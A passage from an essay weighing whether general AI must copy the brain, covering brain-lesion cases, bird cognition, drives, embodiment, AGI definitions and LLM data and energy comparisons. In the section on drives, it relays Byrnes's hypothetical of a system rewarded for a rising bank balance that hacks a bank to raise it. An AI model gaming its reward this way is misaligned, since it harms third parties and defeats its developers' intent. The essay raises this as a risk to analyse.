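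The first objection fits the dispensable-details view quite well. According to *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms*, the Wrights developed simple models of lift from birds, tested them in wind tunnels and built a machine with wings. They left out feathers and flapping. But nobody has shown which parts of the brain are needed for intelligence, as wings were for the Wrights' machine, and which can be left out.

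The second objection limits the analogy more. An aeroplane can be good without being able to land on a branch, but on most definitions a system must be able to learn new jobs to be an AGI. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, which for him includes powerful research tools that are worse than people in other ways. A system meant to match people in all their abilities has less room to leave out features of the brain.

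The third objection is weaker, because engineers have often built things before they had a theory of them. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and engineers built LLMs without a theory of intelligence. Still, builders without a theory need quick, cheap tests. The Wrights could see within seconds whether a glider flew. The analogy holds best for brain features whose absence such a test would reveal, and which a builder can replace by spending more on chips or data.

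### People who lack large parts of the brain

In 2015, Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. The cerebellum normally contains more than half of the brain's neurons. Her mother said she couldn't stand unaided until she was 4 or walk unaided until 7, and that her speech was hard to understand until she was 6. She had never run or jumped. As an adult, she had mild to moderate coordination problems and slurred her words slightly, but she understood language normally, and she had married and had a child.

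This suggests that you can develop ordinary language and live an ordinary life without a cerebellum. However, a neurological examination might miss subtle problems with reasoning, and other evidence suggests that the cerebellum helps with thinking. In 1998, Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman reported that 20 patients with diseases of the cerebellum had problems with planning, abstract reasoning and verbal fluency. Most people born without a cerebellum have had years to adapt, which may be why they sometimes do better than adults who lose part of it.

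Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. The children usually end up weak on the opposite side of the body and blind in half of their field of view. In 2004, Pulsifer and colleagues reported on intelligence and language in 71 of these children. For most of those they could follow up, IQ changed by less than 15 points after the operation. Many had low scores both before and after it. Results depended heavily on the cause of the epilepsy, and children whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth did worst.

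Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested how well people with one hemisphere recognise faces and words. In most adults, the left hemisphere specialises in words and the right is more important for faces. The patients averaged over 80% correct on faces and on words, whichever hemisphere remained, but did significantly worse than people with both hemispheres. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and functioned well. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, with unusually strong connections between them.

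The hemispheres are near copies of each other, so someone with only one still has almost every kind of part that the brain contains. The surgery shows that people can manage with about half the usual amount of cortex, but it is weak evidence that a builder can leave out any particular feature. The cerebellum is a different kind of structure, so its absence is better evidence that a builder can leave out a whole component. But the cortex may take over some of the cerebellum's work, which would be unsurprising if Overmann is right that both run versions of the same algorithm.

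### Birds reason without a layered cortex

Anatomists once thought that most of a bird's forebrain corresponded to the basal ganglia, structures that lie beneath the cortex in mammals. They now think much of it does the job of the cortex, though its neurons form clusters instead of six-layered sheets. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) discusses evidence that birds evolved their complex brains independently.

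Some birds do well on tests designed for apes. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box of food with a particular stone. They then took the box away and later offered each raven a choice of objects, including the stone. The ravens usually took the stone, kept it and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They also learned to save a token they could exchange for food. Kabadayi and Osvath saw this as flexible planning. Lind (2018) replied that a simple model of learning from rewards could produce similar results, so the ravens may not have been thinking about the future. The same model reproduced results from planning tests in great apes, so this objection doesn't show that birds plan any worse than apes.

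Birds also pack neurons tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, although its brain is much smaller. So raw brain size isn't what matters, and neither is having a six-layered cortex. But birds may have kept the local circuitry, which is the part a builder most wants to know about. Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that fibres in the sensory areas of pigeon and owl forebrains run in two directions at right angles, much like the connections within and between columns of mammalian cortex. Byrnes thinks a column in a human, a column in a rat and an equivalent bundle of cells in a bird do similar calculations.

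If so, the evidence from birds suggests that the connections between cells matter more than where the cells sit. A program has no physical layers, only a pattern of connections, so builders can ignore the six layers but may still need the pattern. No bird has shown anything like human general intelligence, so the evidence from birds can't show whether the human version needs something that only mammals have.

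### How removing parts can mislead

Thompson's circuit shows that a part can do work that nobody notices. A copy without the cells that have no path to the output would have worked badly, and a builder couldn't have learned why from the wiring diagram, where those cells look unnecessary.

Thompson also found that testing cells one at a time could be misleading. Holding any one of certain cells in one corner constant made too little difference for his automatic test to detect, but holding all of them constant had a quite noticeable effect. Suppose each of five cells adds 0.2% to a circuit's score, and the test can't detect changes smaller than 0.5%. Each cell looks useless, but removing all five lowers the score by 1%. Backups make the problem worse, because if either of two parts can do an essential job, removing one does no harm but removing both makes the system fail.

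A damaged human brain has a further advantage over an incomplete machine. It developed from a human genome, with human drives and years of ordinary childhood, and its remaining parts could reorganise around the gap. In epilepsy patients, some abilities may have moved to the healthy hemisphere before surgery. So when a person does well without some part of the brain, it shows that the rest of a developing human brain can make up for the loss, but a machine may lack those other parts.

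These problems don't all favour copying more of the brain. Removing part of an adult's brain can make that part look more important than it is, because the other parts have learned to rely on it. Schmahmann and Sherman's patients might have reasoned better if they had grown up without the parts they lost.

### What a fair test would look like

To test whether intelligence needs a particular feature of the brain, researchers would first have to choose which abilities to measure, including learning new skills over a long period, since some features may matter only then. They would build two versions of a system, one with the feature and one with a simpler substitute or nothing in its place. They would train both from scratch with the same amount of data and computing power, tuning the other settings to suit each version. Removing the feature from a finished system would be a different test,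 closer to a stroke in a developed brain than to being born without a cerebellum.

The researchers would also need to remove features in groups. Thompson's method is a reasonable model. He held a random cell constant, kept the change if performance didn't suffer, and went on to another cell with the earlier changes still in place. This builds up a large set of parts that a system can lose all at once. But if two parts can substitute for each other, the method removes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. The researchers should therefore run it several times in different orders. They should also try systems of different sizes, because a feature that makes no difference in a small network might matter in a large one.

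If the version without the feature does just as well, builders can leave the feature out of that design. If it does worse, the feature may be essential, the substitute may have been poor, or more training might close the gap at a price a company would pay. Nobody can yet run the full test for general intelligence, because it requires a working AGI. Until then, researchers can test features only on narrower abilities, such as keeping old skills while learning new ones.

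## Does general competence require the full range of human functions?

People who hold the full-function view disagree about whether a machine would need a body, emotions, a social life, or several of these. They can also mean two different things by "need". One claim is that a machine can't become generally competent without some function, just as a child can't learn to talk without contact with language. The other is that the function is part of what they mean by general competence, so a machine without it fails by definition. Evidence from people who lack a function is relevant to the first claim but can't settle the second.

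### A body and senses

Turing's 1950 test asks a judge to hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and work out which is which. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, propose an "embodied Turing test" instead. A robotic or simulated animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the real animal. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They want researchers to work up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, and they judged that no AI system was then close to passing.

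Typed conversation has been much easier. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a 2025 experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.

Zador and colleagues base their case for starting with the body on evolution. Animals were adapting to new situations and generalising from few observations hundreds of millions of years ago, whereas abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old, according to Hans Moravec. They infer that most of the work of building general AI is matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human level would be much smaller. They also point out that although chess programs could beat any human, nobody had built an effective system that could take a chess set down from a shelf, set up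 the pieces and move them.

This argument shows the order in which evolution built human abilities, but engineers might not have to follow it. Zador has already given up one version of the claim. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, he said that until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted no language model would be any good without "grounding", meaning experience of the things words refer to. An early version failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, which he took as support for his view. GPT-4 later explained the problem at length. He now thinks language is in some sense a closed system, so a model can give a reasonable answer to almost any verbal question from words alone.

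Zador still thinks language is only a tiny part of what people do. He answers the comparison between AI and aircraft much as The Algorithmic Bridge did, by pointing out that a 747 can't catch a fish. To him, AI means the ability to do anything a person can do. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he writes that nature has already solved many of the central challenges facing AI.

The reply works if you accept his definition. A machine needs physical skills to wash dishes, but that doesn't tell us whether it needs them to do research or learn a language. Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) make a causal claim in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, arguing that intelligence emerges when a system integrates perception, memory, control and action. They point to robots that learn what objects are for by handling them. But GPT-4's answer about spaghetti suggests that a system can learn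 some of the same things by reading.

### Emotions and drives

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need emotions to make sensible decisions. One of his patients, whom he called Elliot, had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and could spend hours on trivial choices. He also lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Damasio proposed that emotional reactions normally rule out bad options before we start reasoning about them.

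Elliot's case suggests that intelligence tests miss something people need to manage their lives. But a machine could get the same benefit from a quick estimate of how good or bad each option is, whether or not it felt anything. Elliot's injury may also have damaged more than his emotions.

Zador thinks the hard problem is balancing many goals. Engineers usually add them up with fixed weights. Suppose a simulated animal's score is 0.7 × food + 0.3 × safety, with each measured from 0 to 10. When a predator approaches, staying to eat a perfect meal scores 7 and running away scores 3, so the animal stays and dies. Real animals change their priorities as the situation changes. Zador wants a robot that washes his dishes, doesn't step on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire. He thinks it needs to trade off its goals about as well as we do, though he doesn't think those goals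 should be the same as ours.

### Which drives would a builder need?

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that a builder could give a brain-like AGI into three groups. He uses "drive" to mean a built-in source of reward. Wanting to get out of debt isn't a drive, because people arrive at that goal by combining their drives with what they have learned.

The first group contains drives a system needs to become intelligent. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity, which helped AI researchers get programs to win the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game gives points so rarely that a program playing only for points has almost nothing to learn from. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since a curious machine could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. So Byrnes suggests that a system may also need a drive to attend to things like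 human speech.

He thinks a builder could probably switch curiosity off later. A system that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this helps. It may also need a drive to attend to speech only early in training. A function can therefore be needed only while a system is becoming intelligent, so testing a finished system without it would wrongly suggest that it was never needed.

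The second group contains all the other human drives, such as those behind love, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust, hunger and fear of spiders. The third contains drives that no animal has, such as one that rewards a system whenever a company's bank balance rises. Byrnes expects developers to include the first group because their systems won't work without it, to skip the second because nobody knows how those drives work in the brain, and to add drives from the third because they are easy to program. He thinks this would be dangerous, since a capable system might find that hacking the bank also raises the balance.

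He argues that human social drives aren't essential to general intelligence, citing people whose drives are unusual. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood language, mathematics, science and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they could, he writes, we would call it AGI without hesitation. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and SM, a patient who has no amygdala (a structure involved in fear) and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ a great deal.

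I think high-functioning sociopaths are good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require the usual set of social drives. They are weaker evidence that a builder can leave out all of them. Byrnes says that high-functioning sociopaths probably have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. Perhaps a child needs some reason to find other people interesting, and any of several drives will do. If so, losing one drive would do little harm, but losing all of them might be disastrous.

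### Do evolved training signals teach the cortex?

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, thinks evolved drives guide what animals learn as well as motivating them. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. Survival couldn't serve as an animal's training signal, because an animal that failed to survive couldn't learn from the failure. Evolution instead produced intermediate rewards for things like play, exploration and attention to faces, which lead the cortex to learn what the animal will need.

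He cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman to show how this could work. In the model, an infant starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and labels the cause as a likely hand. It also has an innate face detector, which draws its attention to eyes. If it assumes that people tend to look towards hands, it can learn to work out where someone is looking. It can then attend to whatever its parent attends to, which helps it imitate and eventually understand what other people think. Two or three crude starting rules can therefore lead to a sophisticated social skill.

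But a fixed circuit in the brainstem can't contain the concept of a scientist, so it is hard to see how it could make someone ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. If an angry face innately makes a child uneasy, a Thought Assessor could learn which thoughts tend to come before the unease, until the thought of having made a mistake is enough to trigger the unease.

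Marblestone offers evidence from three kinds of animal:

- In mice, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. You would expect this if evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly generic.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the song of the bird's tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.
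- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

These findings show that brains use many specialised training signals, but not that general intelligence depends on those signals, since fruit flies have them too. Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and that testing it would probably take some brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years. He also notes that many AI researchers don't think an AGI needs the brain-like design Byrnes expects, because a large enough LLM might not need a built-in world model or continued learning after training.

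If Marblestone is right, a builder doesn't have to reproduce every human function but does have to find a good set of training signals. The search could still be long if the signals work only in combination and the builder can't test them one at a time.

### Social life, and several requirements at once

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) takes an argument about social life from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people differ from other animals because they copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. On this account, the intelligence that helps people adapt belongs to the group more than to any one mind. This is a good reason to think a machine needs access to what earlier generations learned, but LLMs get a lot of that from text, without living among people.

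A machine may also need to understand people. Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, reviews the evidence on whether LLMs can do this and leaves the question open. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most tests of inferring what someone believes or intends. The same year, Shapira and colleagues found that LLMs did much worse when researchers reworded such tests to be misleading or presented them in unfamiliar ways.

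His main thesis is that general intelligence has many requirements, and that meeting one doesn't meet the others. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He lists 23 requirements, reduced from an initial 30. Each one has to be something any general intelligence would need, and it can't follow from another requirement. It also has to belong to its own level of description and have support from at least two of four independent research traditions: AI research, anthropology, law, and economics.

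One of his examples is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. AI researchers ask whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens. Anthropologists trace human concepts to bodily experience. A lawyer would say that someone whose words had no connection to the world couldn't testify or make a contract, and an economist would say that markets need statements about real goods.

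Bakshi argues that requirements at different levels can't be reduced to each other, much as the laws of economics can't be restated as laws of physics. He concludes that neither a single architectural advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI. I don't think this follows. Economics doesn't reduce to chemistry, but one chemical discovery can make fertiliser cheap and transform a country's economy. One advance in AI could likewise meet several requirements at once, even if nobody could describe them all in the same terms. Bakshi's conclusion needs evidence that progress on one requirement leaves the others unchanged. To his credit, he makes five predictions and says which benchmark results would refute each.

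It's also hard to show that a requirement applies to any general intelligence, because people are the only known example, as Bakshi acknowledges. He relies on his first criterion to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have, but there is no second example to check it against. The legal part of his case for symbol grounding shows the difficulty. Being unable to make a contract would keep a system out of court but wouldn't obviously stop it from learning.

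### Can anyone model a brain well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith are more pessimistic in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, so a machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. They say mathematics can't capture that kind of system. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the planets follow the same equations every year, but a brain keeps changing its own structure and responds differently in different contexts, so its past behaviour isn't a reliable sample of its future behaviour. They conclude that AGI is impossible.

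If their premises are right, this is a serious problem for whole brain emulation, which tries to match a particular brain. But brain-inspired AGI only has to learn and reason as well as people do, even if it never has the same thoughts as any person, so its builders don't need to predict what any brain will do next. Similarly, weather models can produce realistic weather even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now. The machine can also keep changing as it learns, so its designers don't have to model all its future behaviour in advance.

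Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. GPT-4.5's results in five-minute conversations with people are evidence against this, though such short chats are a fairly easy test of language mastery.

### People without sight, hearing or control of their limbs

The most direct way to test whether a human function is necessary is to study people who have never had it. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied blind children in the 1980s and found that their language developed much as it does in sighted children. The blind children even learned words for seeing. When told to "look up", a blind girl of about three reached up with her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had worked out a meaning for "look" that made sense for someone who had never seen.

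Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. A teacher began spelling words into her hand when she was six, and she went on to earn a college degree and write several books. Her case doesn't show what a person deaf-blind from birth could learn, because she could see and hear for more than a year and a half. Clear evidence about deaf-blindness from birth is hard to find because some of its common causes, such as rubella during pregnancy, can also damage the brain. If a child develops slowly, it is difficult to tell whether the missing senses are responsible.

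The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy from birth and couldn't speak or control his limbs. From the age of 11 he typed with a stick attached to his forehead. His autobiographical book *Under the Eye of the Clock* won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987.

So people can be generally intelligent without sight, and without ever having walked, talked or picked things up. This is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't require skilled movement or every human sense. It doesn't show that a mind can do without all the senses and movement at once. Keller had touch, taste and smell, while Nolan could see and hear and had some control of his head. Both also had bodies that got hungry and felt pain.

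Zador could also reply that these people inherited brains that evolved in animals that saw and moved. If that history built something essential into the brain, a blind child has it but a machine may not. Studying people can't distinguish this possibility from the simpler one that bodies don't matter much. A system that learns only from text is a better test because it has neither a body nor an evolutionary history.

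Keller's case supports the social argument better than the bodily one. She had invented signs to communicate with her family, but she learned language only after someone taught her. A machine may likewise need some form of teaching, and text written by people might provide it.

### How much depends on the definition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. From it they take ten broad abilities, and each counts for 10% of the total score:

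| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

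In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models, so the table is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. In a personal forecast accompanying Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja put a 50% chance on a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

This definition leaves out much of what the full-function view asks for. Hendrycks and colleagues include vision and hearing but exclude movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. They test whether a system understands emotions and other people's beliefs, but don't require it to feel anything or have human drives.

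Including different abilities would noticeably change the scores. If movement and touch were added with the same weight as the other abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on both, its total would fall from 57% to 47.5%. If vision, hearing and speed were dropped, it would get 44 of the remaining 70 points, or 63%. A deaf-blind adult could score at most 80% on the original scale, because vision and hearing are worth 20%. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale for machines, but this shows that a system could be as generally intelligent as Helen Keller and still score well below 100%.

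A high total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed about whether even human intelligence is general. LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and only think they are general because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he thinks the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable,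 given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and play it brilliantly.

LeCun answered by calculating that brains can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing 32 bits, can be in only 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states.

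The same calculation would make any computer anyone could build "specialised", and almost all of those tasks are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. So it refutes the idea that people can learn everything, which Hassabis hadn't claimed. LeCun agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle compute anything a computer can, but thought people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

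The definition of "general" affects which human functions a builder has to copy. If it means being as efficient as people at the things people do, a machine may need many human specialisations, including some that evolution built in. If it means being able to learn a very wide range of things eventually, most human functions look optional, and the builder mainly needs a good learning method and enough suitable experience for the machine to learn from.

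## What do AI systems not closely modelled on the brain show?

LLMs are the closest thing researchers have to an experiment on whether general intelligence needs a brain-like design. If an LLM can do something, a machine can do it without copying the brain. An LLM's failures are harder to interpret, because more computing power or an engineering idea unrelated to the brain might fix them. The experiment is also contaminated, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote. For example, an LLM that can explain a joke has been trained on many explanations written by people.

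### Where the main ideas came from

Today's neural networks descend from a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, in which a neuron fires if its total input reaches a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) added a way to learn the strengths of the connections. The National Academies' workshop record *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) lists the perceptron and convolutional networks among the designs that were influenced by the brain's architecture.

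The 2017 review by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues credits experience replay to theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games stored its recent moves and their results, then trained on random samples from the store. Successive moments in a game are very similar, so learning from them in order would make the program forget more of what it had already learned. The hippocampus also replays recent experience during rest and sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992 to speed up learning from rewards, so engineers might well have arrived at it without the neuroscience.

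Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and it became powerful when engineers ran it on graphics chips with millions of images. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, partly for speed. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, which left most of a parallel chip idle. A transformer processes all the words in a training passage at once.

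Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra concludes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little" in its machinery. He analysed citations between the two fields and found that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page lists two replies. One is that citations miss the people who carried ideas between the fields. Backpropagation is a fair example, because David Rumelhart, who helped popularise it in 1986, was a psychologist. The other is that many design choices in current AI parallel properties of the brain, which is weaker evidence of influence because engineers and evolution can arrive at the same solution separately.

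In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discusses how neuroscience and AI diverged. The magazine's caption to the interview suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zador, Richards and colleagues, calls neuroscience "an important driver of progress" in AI and asks for more investment in combining the two. Sussillo, LeCun, Bengio and others signed it. Another essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts instead that AI will probably keep moving away from neuroscience.

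### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but simpler methods overtook those programs as computers got faster. In chess, programs that relied on human knowledge lost to programs that relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

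Image recognition gives a good measurement of the effect. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a vision transformer, which mostly lacked a convolutional network's built-in assumptions that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere. It split a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 squares and treated them like the words of a sentence. At the start of training, it had no information about which squares were next to each other.

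With 1.3 million training images, the transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, and with 14 million it did about as well. After training on 303 million, the largest version scored 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the computing time to train. In this experiment, roughly ten times as much data made up for the lack of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions, so a company with enough images could do without them.

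Training at a large scale made the assumptions built into convolutional networks unnecessary, but they did no harm. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and found that they matched vision transformers trained with similar computing power.

Sutton's essay criticised programming what people know into AI systems, which doesn't make it an argument against brain-inspired AGI. He thought builders should include only general methods that can discover such things for themselves, and Byrnes wants to copy that kind of method from the cortex. Sutton doesn't think LLMs fulfil his lesson. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they are a dead end, because they imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

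The transformer's success may also be partly due to the chips it runs on. On a 2026 podcast, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, Sussillo discussed whether AI research is now locked into using transformers on graphics chips. If it is, a more brain-like design could lose to transformers today because it runs poorly on those chips, even if it would learn more from each example.

### How much data does each need?

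LLMs see far more text than any person, yet in Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the host says they have a small fraction of human capabilities. Many people take this as evidence that the brain learns by a much better method. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons.

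A 12-year-old has heard something like 100 million words. This figure is a generous rounding, since recordings of young children suggest a few million adult words a year. The largest training sets that developers of open models have disclosed run to about 40 trillion tokens, so the ratio is about 400,000 to one. (The post's author calls this roughly four orders of magnitude, but it is more than five.)

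But children also see things. The author estimates how much information passes along the optic nerve by age 12:

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

The factor of 1.2 allows for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene as the first. The rate per fibre comes from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Forty trillion tokens at about 4 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child's eyes deliver about 15 times as much information as the text. LeCun made a similar calculation in 2024 with higher rates, and his figures would give a ratio of about 170.

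Byrnes replied that people blind from birth are just as intelligent as sighted people, except on tasks that depend on sight. Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. How much this weakens the comparison between a child's data and an LLM's depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes thinks vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, though he hadn't checked the figure. If he is right, a blind child gets at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, less than a sixth of what the LLM gets from text. The post's author guesses that the other senses together might supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind child still gets far more than the LLM. Either way, blind people do well with much less data than sighted people, so the volume of visual input can't be what makes people intelligent.

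The post's better argument is about what a learner already knows. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game in which the objects looked like ladders, spikes and keys. Players finished in under two minutes, but they took over 20 when the experimenters disguised the objects and surfaces, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes hardly affected a reinforcement learning program in a similar game, because it had started with no knowledge of objects such as ladders. Someone who learns to drive in 30 hours likewise draws on almost two decades of experience of moving around in the world.

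Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours with Waymo's billions of simulated miles is unfair. He claims that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what the self-driving companies did. The author replied that such a system would be too big for a car's computer and would need some new ideas, though probably not exotic ones. The author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person from two years of varied driving.

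EfficientZero V2 is an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, then practises by using the model to predict the results of different actions. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15 of them. It did far worse than people on some others, scoring 100 on *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game.

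Byrnes doesn't think replacing real practice with imagined practice should count as efficiency in this comparison. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million relevant. People also imagine things, but they mostly don't take in anything new while doing so. This seems right as a claim about how brains differ from current AI, but imagined games would still be useful to a company with plenty of chips and little data.

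Brains are also bigger. The post's author compares about 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, and suggests that a larger network needs less data. Researchers have measured how an LLM's error falls with size and data:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. The usual way of dividing a fixed amount of computing power between weights and tokens makes the second and third terms about equal. An infinitely large network has no second term, so its third term can double without raising its total error above the original network's. With β at about 0.37, the third term doubles when the data shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2*, another LessWrong post, likewise estimates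 that size can reduce the data needed by at most about tenfold, while the gap is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. So size explains only a little of the gap, unless the formula fails for networks far larger than those it describes.

Engineers can also give a network useful biases with relatively little training data. In an experiment that the June post describes, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on simple computer-generated patterns before it saw any text. Each pattern followed a hidden rule, which the network had to infer to predict what came next. Around 160 million tokens of these patterns helped it learn language more than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did, and it then learned up to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from scratch. Evolution may have given people useful biases in a similar way, but the patterns were not based on neuroscience.

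The author concludes that more efficient learning will mostly require more computation, so training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the capacity of the best consumer graphics chip. Byrnes has guessed that one such chip would be enough. This difference matters a lot in the search for a working design, because if Byrnes is right, a small laboratory could afford to run many trials.

### How much energy does each use?

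| Activity | Energy | How to get the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A brain's first 20 years | 3.5 MWh | 20 watts × about 175,000 hours |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | about 21,600 MWh | 30.84 million chip-hours, as Meta reported, × 700 watts |
| One minute of a brain's activity | 0.33 Wh | 20 watts × 1/60 of an hour |
| One median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | Google's measurement in its own data centres, 2025 |

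Training this LLM, which Meta released in 2024, took about 6,000 times as much energy as a human brain uses while a person grows up. The training figure is rough because it leaves out cooling and assumes that the chips ran at full power. If we count the person's whole body, at about 100 watts, the ratio falls to about 1,200.

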